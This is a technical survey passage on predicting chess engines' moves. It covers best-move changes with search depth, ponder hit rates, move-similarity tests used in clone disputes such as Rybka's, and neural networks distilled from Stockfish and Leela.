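In 1997 Hyatt and Monty Newborn had Crafty search a set of positions from real games to a depth of 14 plies and recorded the best move after every round. Heinz (1998) repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought. As he explains in *Experimental Results* (1999), he removed duplicates, which left 343 positions, and counted "best changes" and "fresh bests". A best change is a round that ends with a different best move from the round before. A fresh best is a change to a move that had not been the best move in any earlier round.

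In rounds 11 to 14, each program changed its best move in about 16% of searches. A search one ply shallower would therefore have predicted the next round's choice about 84% of the time. About 30–50% of the new best moves had not been chosen in any earlier round. In many of the other changes, the program returned to its choice from two rounds earlier. This often happens when a few moves have nearly equal scores, because searches to odd and even depths end on different players' moves and can favour different candidates.

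Heinz gives separate counts in *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions* (1999), *Experimental Results for the Middlegame Positions* (1999) and *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions* (1999). Averaging them over rounds 11 to 14 gives these rates of change:

| Positions | DarkThought | Crafty |
|---|---|---|
| Opening (106) | 16.5% | 19.8% |
| Middlegame (107) | 17.3% | 15.4% |
| Later, mostly endgame (130) | 14.0% | 13.1% |
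| All (343) | 15.8% | 15.9% |

Heinz considered the middlegame positions the hardest for both programs to decide, but the evidence for this is weak, since Crafty changed its move more often in the openings. From round 9 on, both programs changed their moves least often in the endgames. Heinz attributed this almost entirely to fewer switches back to the move from two rounds earlier.

Between rounds 11 and 14, DarkThought found 83 fresh moves and Crafty found 91, in 343 positions each. So in at least 73% of positions, the final choice had already ranked first at some point in the first ten rounds. A predictor who listed every move that ranked first in those rounds would usually have the right move on the list, but wouldn't know which one it was.

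### Later replications

With only 343 positions, Heinz could not tell whether the changes die out at greater depths. *The law of diminishing returns* (Schröder, 2002) gives statistics from more than 100,000 searches by Schröder's program Rebel. The best move changed in 38.9% of searches at ply 2, 15.5% at ply 10, 5.7% at ply 14 and 2.9% at ply 16. These figures probably exaggerate the drop, because nearly all the searches reached ply 6 but only 2,471 reached ply 16, and a search gets that far most easily in simple positions, where the best move is more stable.

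Guid and Bratko (2007), in *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper*, avoided this by searching every position to the same depth. They ran Crafty and a stronger program, Rybka, to 12 plies on more than 40,000 positions from World Championship matches. In positions evaluated at 0 to 1 pawn, the last round changed Crafty's move 23.2% of the time and Rybka's 19.0%. At evaluations of 2 pawns or more, the rates were 17.9% and 12.2%. In nearly level positions, Crafty changed its move 25.3% of the time before move 20 of the game and 19.3% after move 50. The rates fell with depth in every group. Guid and Bratko also describe an earlier experiment in which Crafty searched to 20 plies and the chance of a new best move fell exponentially.

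These rates are for one extra ply, but a predictor with much less computing power will search several plies less deeply than the program. Errors accumulate with each missing ply, though more slowly than they would if the program never returned to an earlier choice.

The hardest positions for a short search are those where a move looks bad until the search is deep enough. Regan's *depth of satisficing* (2015) gives the example of a sacrifice, whose value can "swing up" late in the search when the compensation appears.

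A Go program's policy network alone can often predict the program's move with much less computation than a full search. Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Stop*, found that in more than half of positions in Go and in NoGo, a variant that forbids captures, the network's first choice was still the best move after two minutes of search. They trained a predictor to estimate how uncertain the current result was, so that the program could stop when more search was unlikely to matter. Their NoGo program ran 2.5 times faster and won about as often as before.

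### Depth in current chess programs

The depth numbers of the 1990s do not apply to today's Stockfish, which discards most branches and searches a few much further than the stated depth. According to the developers' FAQ, version 15.1 searches about 1.5 times as many positions for each additional ply at high depths. At that rate, stopping one ply early saves only about a third of the work, while stopping ten early saves more than 98%.

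Matches between copies of Stockfish 9 at different depths suggest that the late changes affect the result less and less. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a copy searching to depth 9 scored 82% against one searching to depth 8, but depth 25 scored only 54% against depth 24. This is indirect evidence about prediction, since two copies can play different moves of equal value and still draw.

Evaluations also change at large depths. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) used Stockfish 17.1 on one thread to evaluate the starting positions of Fischer random chess. Most of the large advantages at depth 10 disappeared with more search. The position with the highest evaluation at depth 30 was not among the highest at shallow depths, and the top group still changed between depths 30 and 40. The average evaluations were stable, so a short search could predict the average much better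 than the exact order.

### Winning the same game twice

If a program always plays the same move in the same position, anyone who beats it once can beat it again by repeating the game. They can also find a win beforehand on their own copy of the program, taking back moves and trying others until a line wins. Even a player expected to score only one point in a hundred games under the Elo formula could use that line to win every game in which the program repeats its moves.

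An engine can repeat an entire game. In *Stockfish giving deterministic results*, a Chess.com user complains that Stockfish 11 kept playing the same game against itself, and a reply points out that running it on several cores breaks the repetition. Researchers who need varied games often add the variation themselves. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) uses games between two copies of Stockfish that started from set openings, with the search depth changed at random by one ply from move to move.

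Ruoss and colleagues' chess network does no search and normally plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. When they put it online, opponents could easily have exploited it by repeating a winning game, so they made it choose at random for the first five moves of each game, with a strong bias toward the best moves. With their setting, a move whose predicted chance of winning is one percentage point below the best move's is about 14% as likely to be chosen, and a move five points below is almost never chosen.

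Even a little variation in a program's play multiplies the preparation needed to beat it. If a program chooses between two moves on each of its first five turns, it can produce 32 sequences against the same replies. If all 32 are equally likely, a win prepared against one of them works in about 3% of games. Opening books and the varied starting positions of computer tournaments have a similar effect.

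After the fifth move, though, Ruoss and colleagues' network was deterministic again, and they could not rule out that opponents would find weaknesses by playing it many times. Varied openings also protect less against flaws that recur in many positions. An attacker can find such flaws by training a program against the target.

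## Predicting one program with another

Someone without a copy of the target program can run a different program and hope that it chooses the same move. Many chess programs already do this during games. In a technique called pondering, they guess the opponent's move during the opponent's turn and start to analyse it.

### How pondering works

Suppose Komodo's search ends with the principal variation rook to e1, knight to f6, bishop to g5. Komodo plays the rook move and predicts that the opponent will reply with the second move of the line, knight to f6. It makes the knight move on its internal board and searches the resulting position while the opponent's clock runs. If the opponent plays the predicted move (a ponder hit), Komodo can continue that search with the time it has saved or move at once, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pondering* explains. If the opponent plays a different move,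 Komodo takes the knight move back and starts a new search from the real position.

The guess costs nothing, since the search has already produced it. But it rests on Komodo's own evaluation, so it is really a forecast of what Komodo would play in the opponent's place. (Some searches use a model of one particular opponent instead.)

### How often the guesses are right

The wiki cites a rule of thumb from Robert Hyatt that about 50% of guesses are right, but strong programs can do better. In *Ponder HIT / MISS rate detection?*, IWB posted two games from 2016 between Stockfish 8 and Komodo 10.2, played with 90 minutes per side plus 30 seconds per move. The game log gives the expected move whenever a guess was wrong, so the forum member Ferdy counted the hits with a script. Stockfish guessed 74 of 102 moves correctly and Komodo 71 of 103, for a combined rate of 71%. Both games were draws, and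 the second ended with a rook repeatedly checking a king, which leaves few replies to choose from.

*Higher than expected by me efficiency of Ponder ON* reports a lower hit rate, 55%, from a larger sample. Laskos ran matches of 1,000 games between Stockfish 8 and Komodo 10.3 at about three seconds per side. He expected about 65% for long games on many processor cores. Rates for today's programs are hard to find, partly because big testing groups switch pondering off. CCRL (2026), for example, bases its blitz list on nearly two million games played without it.

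The rate also depends on which two programs are playing. In *Ponder hit rate of the "Litos" to Rybka 3/4*, IWB counted hits by Fire, one of a group of programs that many testers regarded as derived from Rybka. Fire guessed 53 of 99 moves by Rybka 4 (54%), but only 37 of 93 by Stockfish 1.7.1 (40%). Fire played only one game against each, so this difference could almost be chance. But IWB had watched a couple of thousand games and reported that these programs often had twice as much time left as Rybka when the game became critical, which rarely happened against other opponents.

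Hyatt replied that correct guesses become more common as two programs get closer in design, and estimated that a program would guess its own moves about 85% of the time. When a program searches to depth D, its guess at the reply rests on only D − 1 plies, one fewer than its twin will search before replying. Hyatt got 85% because one extra ply changed Crafty's choice about 15% of the time. Uri Blass objected that the choice also depends on what is in the memory table and, with several processors, on chance, so only a test could settle the figure. Hyatt's estimate looks too high, at least for fast games, because Laskos puts Komodo's agreement with itself at only about 65% when thinking times are very short.

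### When most of the guesses are right and most of the time is wasted

In *Pondering?*, Shawul complained about how his program behaved after wrong guesses, when its score could change drastically. In the same discussion, the programmer H. G. Muller showed that a program with a good hit rate can still waste a lot of its pondering time. In his example, a program guesses 30 of 50 moves correctly, but the opponent spends only one second on each of those and 15 seconds on each of the other 20. The program has a hit rate of 60%, but it spends 300 of its 330 seconds of pondering on the wrong moves.

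Muller had reason to expect this pattern because obvious moves, such as the only way to recapture a queen, are easy to guess and programs play them quickly. When the opponent takes a long time, its search has often switched to a different move, and the guess, which comes from a shallower search, is likely to be the earlier one.

The move times in IWB's first game show a weaker version of the same pattern. The two programs correctly guessed 59 of 83 moves (71%), but those moves took up only 59% of their pondering time. A program spent an average of 97 seconds on moves its opponent had guessed and 165 seconds on the others.

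Wrong guesses still have some value, because they fill the memory table with positions that may come up later by another route. In Laskos's matches between two copies of Komodo, pondering was worth 115 Elo points, while doubling the thinking time was worth 149. The gain would have been far smaller if 90% of the pondering time had been useless. SCCT's *Deep Brain rating*, based on 2,586 games between copies of a single program, puts the gain from pondering at 65 points on one processor core and about 100 on four.

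Hyatt used tens of thousands of games to test several ways a program might avoid the waste by not committing to one guess. Searching the opponent's position as a whole, without choosing a reply, came last, around 50 points behind the simple method. Switching to the second most likely reply when the opponent took a long time was nearly as good as the simple method.

### Counting agreement in thousands of positions

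Ponder hits come from the positions that arise in a game, while similarity testing gives every program the same positions and counts how often two of them choose the same move.

Don Dailey's first version, which rjgibert quotes in *Clone detection test*, used 1,000 positions at a tenth of a second each. Dailey and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman had collected them to compare programs' playing style with people's, so few of them depended on tactics. Unrelated programs agreed in 519 to 594 positions, and versions of the same program or suspected relatives in 595 or more, so there was no gap between the two groups. After Dailey released the tool, a critic pointed out that chance alone can move a count out of 1,000 by about 30 either way. The released tool had 2,000 positions, and later versions had the 8,238 described earlier.

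*Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections* reports the larger set, which Hair ran in 2011. To cancel out differences in strength, he allowed ten milliseconds per position for Houdini 1.5 and doubled the time for every 100 Elo points that a program was weaker, so the weakest had about a second. He picked 37 programs that did not seem closely related, which made 666 pairs. On average, the two programs in a pair chose the same move in 45.7% of positions, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. Related programs agreed much more often. The two Toga rows below come from a separate run, with a tenth of a second per position.

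| Pair | Same move |
|---|---|
| Toga II 1.3 with itself | 98.6% |
| Toga II 1.3 and Toga II 3.1.2 | 79% |
| Houdini 1.00 and RobboLito | 71.2% |
| Loop 2007 and Fruit 2.1 | 71.1% |
| Philou 3.5.1 and Stockfish 2.0 | 61.2% |
| Rybka 1.0 Beta and Fruit 2.1 | 56.9% |
| 666 apparently unrelated pairs | 45.7% on average |

Toga's 98.6% also suggests that the 70% self-agreement of some other programs came partly from how people ran the test. Hair says in *Adam Hair's article on Pairwise comparison of engines* that he later learned to raise the self-agreement of programs such as Houdini by clearing their memory between positions.

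More recent programs fall in a similar range. In *sim03*, FireFather ran the programs on 2,000 positions and listed the closest match for each. Stockfish 15 agreed most often with Stockfish 14.1, in 64% of positions. Komodo 13's closest match was Stockfish 9, at 51%. Leela's was Fat Fritz, another network that runs inside Leela's software, at 56%.

### An error in the tool, or perhaps not

Schröder (2019) reported in *SIM new version* that Dailey's tool had been recording the wrong move in some positions. This happened in "fail-high" cases, in which a move scores above the upper limit of the search and the program has to search again. The corrected version measured 64% agreement between Stockfish and the program Xiphos, whereas the old tool had measured 45–50% for the top programs. Suspected copies from 2010–2015 no longer stood out, and Schröder asked whether testers had wrongly accused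 the programs' authors.

He posted this on 1 April, and a reader immediately pointed out the date. Ferdy ran the corrected tool at a fifth of a second per position and found that Stockfish 10 agreed with Xiphos in 52.9% of positions and with itself in 64.5%, far from Schröder's result. A later comparison on rebel13.nl tested Dailey's original tool and a successor, SIMEX, at five speeds. SIMEX gave only somewhat higher rates. Its makers attributed the difference to how the two tools work and still considered the original accurate. The error may have been real, but there is little reason to think it invalidates the older comparisons.

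### What quiet positions do to the rates

Unrelated programs agree in about 46% of test positions, while Stockfish and Komodo guessed 71% of each other's moves in real games. The longer thinking time is one reason for the difference. Another is that Dailey had removed the positions in which many programs clearly agreed on the best move, leaving mostly choices between near-equal moves.

Ordinary games contain many easy moves. *Some experimental "similarity" data* describes tests in which a program's author removed parts of its search and checked whether it still chose the same move. More than half of all moves were easy by that measure. Even a smaller share could account for much of the agreement between programs. If two programs agree in every easy position and in 46% of the others, and 40% of positions are easy, their overall match rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.46, or about 68%.

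A match rate means little unless we know which positions it was measured on. SIMEX comes with several sets, and the 1,500 positions of the Strategic Test Suite are so easy that all sorts of programs looked suspiciously alike on them. In *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum*, Whittington and Schröder replaced Dailey's selection with 160,000 positions drawn at random from a huge collection, in equal numbers from four phases of the game. Searching one ply ahead, Fire 7.1 and Stockfish 7 agreed on just over 70% to nearly 90% of these positions, depending on the phase, compared with 78% of Dailey's.

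### Shared strength or shared design?

Two programs might choose the same move because both are strong and find the best one, or because they evaluate and search in similar ways. If strength were the main cause, any two strong programs should agree more often than two weaker ones, whoever wrote them. If design were the main cause, related programs should agree even when one is much stronger.

Most of the evidence suggests that how often two programs agree depends more on their design than on their strength. Dailey gave Stockfish 1.6 two and a half times as long per position, which brought it closer to Rybka in strength. It still chose the same move as it had with less time in 846 of 1,000 positions. Its agreement with Rybka rose from 554 positions to 565, a difference well within chance.

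Hair later extended his comparison to 83 programs, or 3,403 pairs, and plotted agreement against the difference in Elo. Most pairs agreed 42% to 52% of the time, and the rate dropped only slightly as the difference grew. Miguel Ballicora, posting as michiguel, asked about an outlier, which was Philou and Stockfish, two programs about 550 points apart that agreed more than 60% of the time.

The history of Crafty supports the same conclusion. According to rebel13.nl, Crafty gained about 220 Elo points between versions 22.0 and 23.3. Its agreement with Fruit rose from 44% to 57%, and with Strelka from 44% to 59%, but the testers saw no such connection with Stockfish. A general gain in strength should have brought it closer to all three. The programs also searched just one ply in these tests, so deeper search can't explain the increases.

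Programs have not converged as they improved. Using the old tool, Schröder found that the top programs of 2019 agreed in 45–50% of positions, about the same as Hair's average from 2011. Much longer searches don't remove the differences either. Levene and Bar-Ilan (2005), in *Comparing move choices of chess search engines*, ran Fritz 8 and Junior 9 for 15 and then 30 minutes on the starting position and a standard set of test positions. They compared the programs' five highest-ranked moves by counting how many appeared on both lists and adding up how many places each move shifted between them. The two programs still differed substantially.

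But search time affects agreement. In SIMEX, programs agreed more often as thinking time rose from 0.1 to 2.5 seconds, and at the longest setting the program Ethereal agreed with three rivals slightly more than 60% of the time. In Ferdy's run, Stockfish 10 with 0.02 seconds matched Stockfish 10 with 0.2 seconds in only 53.9% of positions, while Xiphos with 0.2 seconds matched it in 52.9%. A close relative is therefore the best substitute for the target program, but it can lose most of that advantage if it gets much less time.

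### Working out which program made the moves

If programs have recognisable habits, it should be possible to infer from a list of moves which program chose them. Suppose a program repeats its own choice 98% of the time and agrees with an unrelated program 46% of the time. If it reproduces ten test moves in a row, and the positions are independent, that favours it over the unrelated program as the source of the moves by about 1,900 to 1 (0.98/0.46, multiplied by itself ten times). Against a close relative that agrees with it 79% of the time, the same result favours it by only about 9 to 1. Attribution is therefore least reliable between closely related programs, where disputes over copying arise.

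The best-known dispute concerned Rybka. On 28 June 2011, the International Computer Games Association disqualified the program from past and future world championships after finding that its author, Vasik Rajlich, had plagiarised Crafty and Fruit, as van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues recount in *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*. The similarity data could not have settled the dispute. Ballicora arranged the programs in a family tree, as biologists do with species, and did not find the agreement between Rybka and Fruit unreasonable. Mark Watkins refined Hair's method and found the agreement abnormally large. Hair thought the data showed only that Fruit had influenced Rybka. In his table, several other programs agreed with Fruit more often than Rybka did.

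One of them was Onno, with 67.8%. Its author, Onno Garms, replied to Hair that he had learned from Fruit's published source code and then written his own program from scratch with many similar algorithms, which is legal and produces similar moves. He also said that in his own test, Onno was even more similar to Loop, whose code he had never seen.

Garms also attacked the statistics. Hair had expressed each rate as a number of standard deviations from the average and included a table showing how rarely such a result should occur by chance. But Hair had chosen the 37 "unrelated" programs himself, and the 666 pairs were not independent, since each program appeared in 36 of them. A simpler problem is that if agreement among unrelated programs followed a bell curve, about 5 of 3,403 pairs would exceed the average by at least three standard deviations by chance.

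Testers still need a cutoff. According to rebel13.nl, some testers wanted to treat 55% as suspicious and others 65%, and a majority settled on 60%. SCCT's *10m2s rating 2021* (2021) excluded programs with 55% or more, unless they were at least 100 Elo stronger than the original. Hair, in *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections Revisited*, suggested using the test as a filter alongside other evidence. Dailey considered it better at clearing a program than at identifying a copy, because a low score probably means that the program is original. This holds only if nobody games the test, and rjgibert warned that someone who wants to disguise a copy can use the tool to find out which changes hide it most easily.

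A high draw rate is another imperfect clue that two programs are related. Pollock (2007), in *CCRL update (1st September 2007)*, found that related programs drew 50–60% of their games with each other, while unrelated programs of similar strength drew 30–35%. Blass replied that a program set to avoid draws might rarely draw even against itself.

When programs switched to neural-network evaluation, testers stopped trusting move matching to reveal copied networks. The *NNUE Research Project* (rebel13.nl, 2021) instead calculates the root-mean-square difference between two programs' evaluations of the same positions. A small difference means that the networks value positions alike. By this measure, Stockfish 13 was closer to the commercial program Fat Fritz 2 (50.9) than to its own predecessor, Stockfish 12 (59.9).

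Cheating detection faces a similar problem, except that the suspect is a person. *Doing Science Faithfully* (2026) traces Regan's work on it to the 2006 world championship match, when Vladimir Kramnik's opponents accused him of using Fritz 9. *Four Data Science Curveballs* defines one of the basic measures as the rate at which the player's moves match the program's first choices. Another measure also counts moves that the program rates equal to its first choice, so the order in which it lists tied moves makes no difference.

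A raw percentage of matching moves can mislead. *Measuring Fidelity to a Computer Agent* explains that a strong player is likely to find a move that stands out, so matching the program there proves little. A match is much stronger evidence when the program rates its move only slightly above many alternatives. Those are also the positions in which programs disagree, so a tester who runs the wrong program may miss the pattern. If the player took only a few moves from a program, as in Keren's experiment, there may be too few matches to detect.

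## Neural networks trained to guess a program's move

Someone who collects enough of a program's moves can train a neural network to guess its next move from the position without searching. Researchers call this distillation, because the network learns to reproduce the choices or evaluations of a stronger, slower program.

Each training example pairs a position with the result of a search the program ran earlier, but leaves out the search tree. Training adjusts the network's parameters to bring its output closer to that result. For a new position, the network computes its output in one fixed calculation, using patterns that accompanied similar results in the examples.

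### Chosen moves, position values and move values

Suppose Stockfish searches the pawn ending with the kings on e6 and e8 and moves the white king to d6. A researcher can train a network to predict the chosen move (d6), the value of the position (almost certainly a win for White), or the value of each move (close to 100% for d6 and f6, about 50% for d5 and f5).

For chosen moves, the loss in one position is

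−ln p(a* | s)

where s is the position, a* is the move the program chose, and p is the probability the network gave it. This is the same log-loss that scores a prediction. The label contains nothing about the other moves, so training penalises the network for putting probability on f6, which wins just as surely.

For values, Ruoss and colleagues convert Stockfish's score in centipawns into a winning chance:

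win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × score))

An advantage of one pawn gives 59%. They divide the scale from 0 to 100% into 128 bins, and the network gives each bin a probability. The losses are

position values: −Σ q(z) ln p(z | s)

move values: −Σ q(z) ln p(z | s, a)

where the sum runs over the bins z. The target q spreads its weight over the bin that contains Stockfish's value and its nearest neighbours, so an answer one bin away costs less than an answer fifty bins away.

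A network trained on values evaluates each legal move, or the position it leads to, and the predicted move is the one with the best value for the player whose turn it is. This takes about 30 evaluations in a typical position, while a network trained on chosen moves needs one.

### What training can't remove

All three losses are forms of cross-entropy. If the target gives each move a probability π(a) and the network gives it p(a), the cross-entropy is −Σ π(a) ln p(a). Since ln p(a) = ln π(a) − ln(π(a)/p(a)), it splits into two parts:

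−Σ π(a) ln p(a) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) + Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/p(a))

The first part is the target's entropy, which depends only on the target program, so training the network cannot reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and network, which training can reduce. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when their probabilities are the same.

Suppose Leela's search gives 60% of its visits to one move and 40% to another. The entropy of this distribution is 0.67. A network that gives these moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.98, so its divergence from the search distribution is 0.31. With perfect training, the loss falls to 0.67 but no lower.

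A single chosen move has no entropy, but the same limit applies when a program varies its moves. If it plays one move 60% of the time and another 40%, the average loss over many runs can't fall below 0.67, and the match rate can't rise above 60%, the accuracy ceiling for that position. Both networks in the example reach that match rate because both rank the 60% move first, so they differ only in their loss.

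### The predictor inside AlphaZero-style programs

AlphaZero-style programs distil their own search by training the policy to predict how the search divides its visits among moves. The next search uses the improved policy, finds somewhat better moves and gives the policy a harder target. This distillation is part of how the programs become strong, and anyone who downloads Leela also gets a predictor of its search. On Ruoss and colleagues' hardware, Leela's policy took about 4 milliseconds per position, while a search of 400 simulations took about 116 milliseconds.

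The policy also influences the search it predicts, because moves with a high policy probability get more visits. If every move had the same average value, the visits would end up roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities, so the forecast would be self-fulfilling. The forecast is wrong when the search finds that a move is much better or worse than its probability suggested.

### Predicting Stockfish

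Ruoss and colleagues built and released ChessBench, a dataset based on 10 million games that people played on Lichess. After removing duplicates, they had about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 evaluated every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion move values. This would have taken one machine about 24 years. The move with the highest value counted as Stockfish's choice.

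To compare the three targets, they trained networks with 9 million parameters on a tenth of the games.

| Training target | Match rate | Rank correlation | Relative Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move values | 63.0% | 0.259 | +492 |
| Position values | 58.5% | 0.215 | +257 |
| Chosen moves | 56.7% | 0.116 | 0 |

The rank correlation is Kendall's, which is the share of pairs of legal moves that the network orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. Ignoring ties, 0.259 means the best network ordered about 63% of pairs correctly. It found Stockfish's first choice far more often than such a low correlation might suggest, probably because the order of thirty mostly bad moves is hard to learn and seldom matters.

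Move values work better largely because they provide more data. Each position supplies one position value and one chosen move, but about 30 move values. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three networks the same 40 million examples, position values did about as well as move values. Chosen moves still came last, probably because each label leaves out Stockfish's evaluations of the other moves.

Some of the misses were unavoidable. When several moves tied for the highest value, the researchers picked one arbitrarily. Ties are common in won positions because the researchers set every forced checkmate to 100%, whether it takes three moves or ten. They also left Stockfish's memory table in place between moves, which gave the moves it examined first slightly weaker evaluations. They don't report how often labelling the same positions again would produce the same moves, so readers can't tell how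 far 63% is from the highest achievable accuracy.

A longer search was no harder to predict. Ruoss and colleagues trained further networks on labels from searches of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds per move and tested each on labels made with the same limit. The match rates were 62.2%, 62.5%, 62.6% and 63.0%. At half a second per move, Stockfish spends about 15 seconds on a position. It may find more moves that a network misses, but its choices may also be more consistent, which would make up for them.

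63% is not impressive compared with the other methods. Stockfish and Komodo predicted about 71% of each other's moves in long games and 55% in very fast ones, without any training on those moves. The positions differ too much for an exact comparison, but a trained network doesn't clearly predict moves better than an unrelated chess program. The network is much faster than the search it imitates, however. The 9-million-parameter network took about 15 milliseconds per position, while Stockfish took 1.5 seconds to label one.

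Networks of this kind also need a lot of data. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) instead uses a language model to write small programs that describe a position, and decision trees learn to evaluate the position from those descriptions. The paper reports that, in a test with much less data than ChessBench offers, this method matched Stockfish's top move 33.5% of the time, against 30.3% for a transformer, the type of network that Ruoss and colleagues used. However, the decision trees gained almost nothing from training on more than 200,000 examples, while the transformer kept improving into the hundreds of millions.

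### Does a larger network predict better?

Ruoss and colleagues' largest network had 270 million parameters and trained on the whole dataset. They report that it was much better than the smaller networks at both playing and solving puzzles, but they don't give its match rate. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* gives a match rate of 63.5% for their most accurate predictor of move values. This is so close to the small network's result that it may not be the large network's.

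The nearest substitute is a separate network of the same size, which Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained on ChessBench's chosen moves in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They compared it with Stockfish 17 at a search depth of 20. On 1,000 test positions, the network's move was Stockfish's first choice 56.3% of the time, among its first three 79.5% of the time and among its first ten 94.2% of the time. The 56.3% is slightly below the small network's 56.7%, but this test was harder because the network had learned from one version of Stockfish under a time limit and was tested against a newer version with a different limit.

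The same network did worse in positions unlike its training data. The researchers had removed all positions with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and the match rate was 30.5% on 1,000 of these. It was 22.7% on the shuffled starting positions of Fischer random chess. Another cause of the lower rates is that a player with three queens usually has many ways to win, and a starting position has many reasonable first moves, so Stockfish's ranking of the moves matters less. In the Fischer random positions, 88.8% of the network's moves were among Stockfish's top ten, out of about 20 legal moves.

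Puzzles are the opposite case, because they have only one good move. The network matched Stockfish on puzzles 70.5% of the time. The rate fell only slightly, to 67.7%, on puzzles with surplus pieces, which training had also excluded.

### Predicting Leela

Monroe and colleagues trained their networks to predict Leela instead of Stockfish. Their examples came from games that Leela played against itself in 2024, searching 600 positions per move with a network of 100 million parameters. The new networks learned the distribution of visits over moves, as Leela's own policy does, but from a fixed set of games. This avoided generating new games, which is the part of training that takes the most compute.

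A Chessformer network with 4 million parameters predicted the search's choice in 58.5% of positions, while a slightly smaller standard transformer reached 56.6%. The difference comes from how they represent the board. A standard transformer learns one fixed description of each square, whereas Chessformer uses the position to calculate how strongly each pair of squares should affect each other. For example, a rook and a distant square on the same open line are closely connected until a pawn blocks the way.

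The result equals the 58.5% for position values in ChessBench, but the target programs and positions were different, so the agreement means little. Randomness in Leela's self-play and positions with several best moves keep the maximum match rate well under 100%, though Monroe and colleagues don't estimate it. If the maximum were 80%, the small network's result would be nearly three-quarters of it.

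### Why the copies play worse than the originals

A network that predicts a program's moves can also play chess by making the moves it predicts. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included several networks and the searches behind them. The last column applies the Elo formula to each gap.

| Network without search | Its rating | Rating with search | Expected score against the search |
|---|---|---|---|
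| AlphaZero's policy | 1777 | 2470 | 2% |
| Leela's policy | 2292 | 2858 | 4% |
| ChessBench, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 2711 | 9% |

For AlphaZero and Leela, the search is their own, with 400 simulations. For the ChessBench network, it is the Stockfish that labelled the data.

The match rate is a poor guide to how large such a gap will be. In the comparison of training targets, the network trained on position values matched Stockfish only 1.8 percentage points more often than the one trained on chosen moves, but was 257 Elo points stronger, enough to score about 81% against it. For Monroe and colleagues' networks, a 1.9-point difference in match rate came with a difference of only 83 Elo points.

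Rare, serious mistakes explain part of this, since they lose games but barely lower the match rate. Strong players who examined the 270-million-parameter network's games found that most of its losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder. In one game it captured a pawn with a bishop, and its opponent trapped the bishop by advancing another pawn.

People punish such mistakes less reliably. The same network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess and only 2299 against programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer two other explanations for the gap. People and programs mostly play within their own groups, so their ratings aren't directly comparable, and people tend to resign when they are losing badly, so the network often doesn't have to finish the game.

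The network had trouble finishing won games. When several moves all led to an easy win, their values fell into the top bin, so the network had no basis for choosing among them. It could start on one way of winning, switch to another on the next move and make no progress. The researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves in these positions. A single such miss is harmless as a prediction because the move still keeps the win, and misses do damage only when a player makes several in a row.

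The network also receives the current position but almost nothing about how the game reached it, so it can't detect that a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. A program that keeps track of the game might avoid the move for that reason, and the network has no way to predict this.

### Drifting into unfamiliar positions

A copy that plays its own games may also reach positions unlike those it was trained on, which came from games it didn't play. After one odd move leads to such a position, the copy is more likely to make another, which takes it further from its training positions.

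This drift doesn't affect someone who only wants to predict the target program's moves one at a time. After a wrong guess, the program still plays its real move, so the next position comes from its own game. The drift returns when the predictor forecasts a whole line, because each guess builds on the position that the previous guesses produced.

Even for single moves, the source of the test positions matters. ChessBench's positions come from games between people, so its match rates measure how often a network predicts Stockfish's move in positions that people reached. Stockfish's own games contain different positions, where the rate could be higher or lower.

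Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, treat this drift as one of two flaws in imitating a search. The other is that the search's visit counts are a noisy guide to the best move for a player that can't search. Leela can enter a complicated position because it will search again on the next turn, but a network without search might do better to avoid it.

### Training past the teacher

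To correct both flaws, Miłosz and colleagues had a released Leela network play against itself without search. They compared the network's estimate of its winning chances before and after each move. Training made a move more likely if the estimate had risen and less likely if it had fallen.

Done on its own, this kind of training soon concentrates on a few moves and stops trying the rest. The researchers therefore added a penalty,

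Σ b(a) ln(b(a)/p(a))

where b(a) is the original network's probability for a move and p(a) is the new network's. This is the same divergence as in the cross-entropy formula, with the original network as the target. It becomes very large if the new network almost abandons a move that the original considered likely. A more common choice is an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability evenly over all legal moves, including the terrible ones.

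They trained each version for 2,000 steps and tested it on 100,000 puzzles.

| Network | Puzzles solved | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9% | – |
| Self-play, no penalty | 94.1% | +10 |
| Self-play, entropy bonus | 94.9% | −6 |
| Self-play, penalty toward the original | 94.9% | +12 |
| Training on puzzle solutions | 96.8% | −258 |

The Elo changes have margins of error of 8 or 9 points, and the researchers trained each version only once, so the order of the self-play versions is uncertain. Their best variant of the penalty gained 17 points, which is small compared with the hundreds of points that search adds and is no evidence that imitation was what limited the network's strength.

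The network in the last row was trained directly on puzzle solutions. It was by far the best at solving puzzles that were not in its training data, but it played chess much worse, scoring only 22% against the original. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the weaker play to the narrow range of training positions. A puzzle always contains a decisive move, while most positions in a game don't.

### The right move is usually near the top

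Miłosz and colleagues also examined the original network's failures. The 100,000 puzzles contained 231,739 positions in which the solver had to find a move, and the network chose the wrong move in 6,840 of them, about 3%. In 71% of these failures, it ranked the correct move second. The correct move was therefore among the network's top two choices in about 99% of the positions.

Further training mainly corrected such near misses. It corrected 29% of the failures in which the solution ranked second, 11% of those in which it ranked third, and none of the 186 in which it ranked sixth or lower. It also corrected none of the 390 failures in which the original network had given the solution a probability below 0.05. In the failures it did correct, the original network had typically given its wrong move a probability only 6.5 percentage points higher than the solution's.

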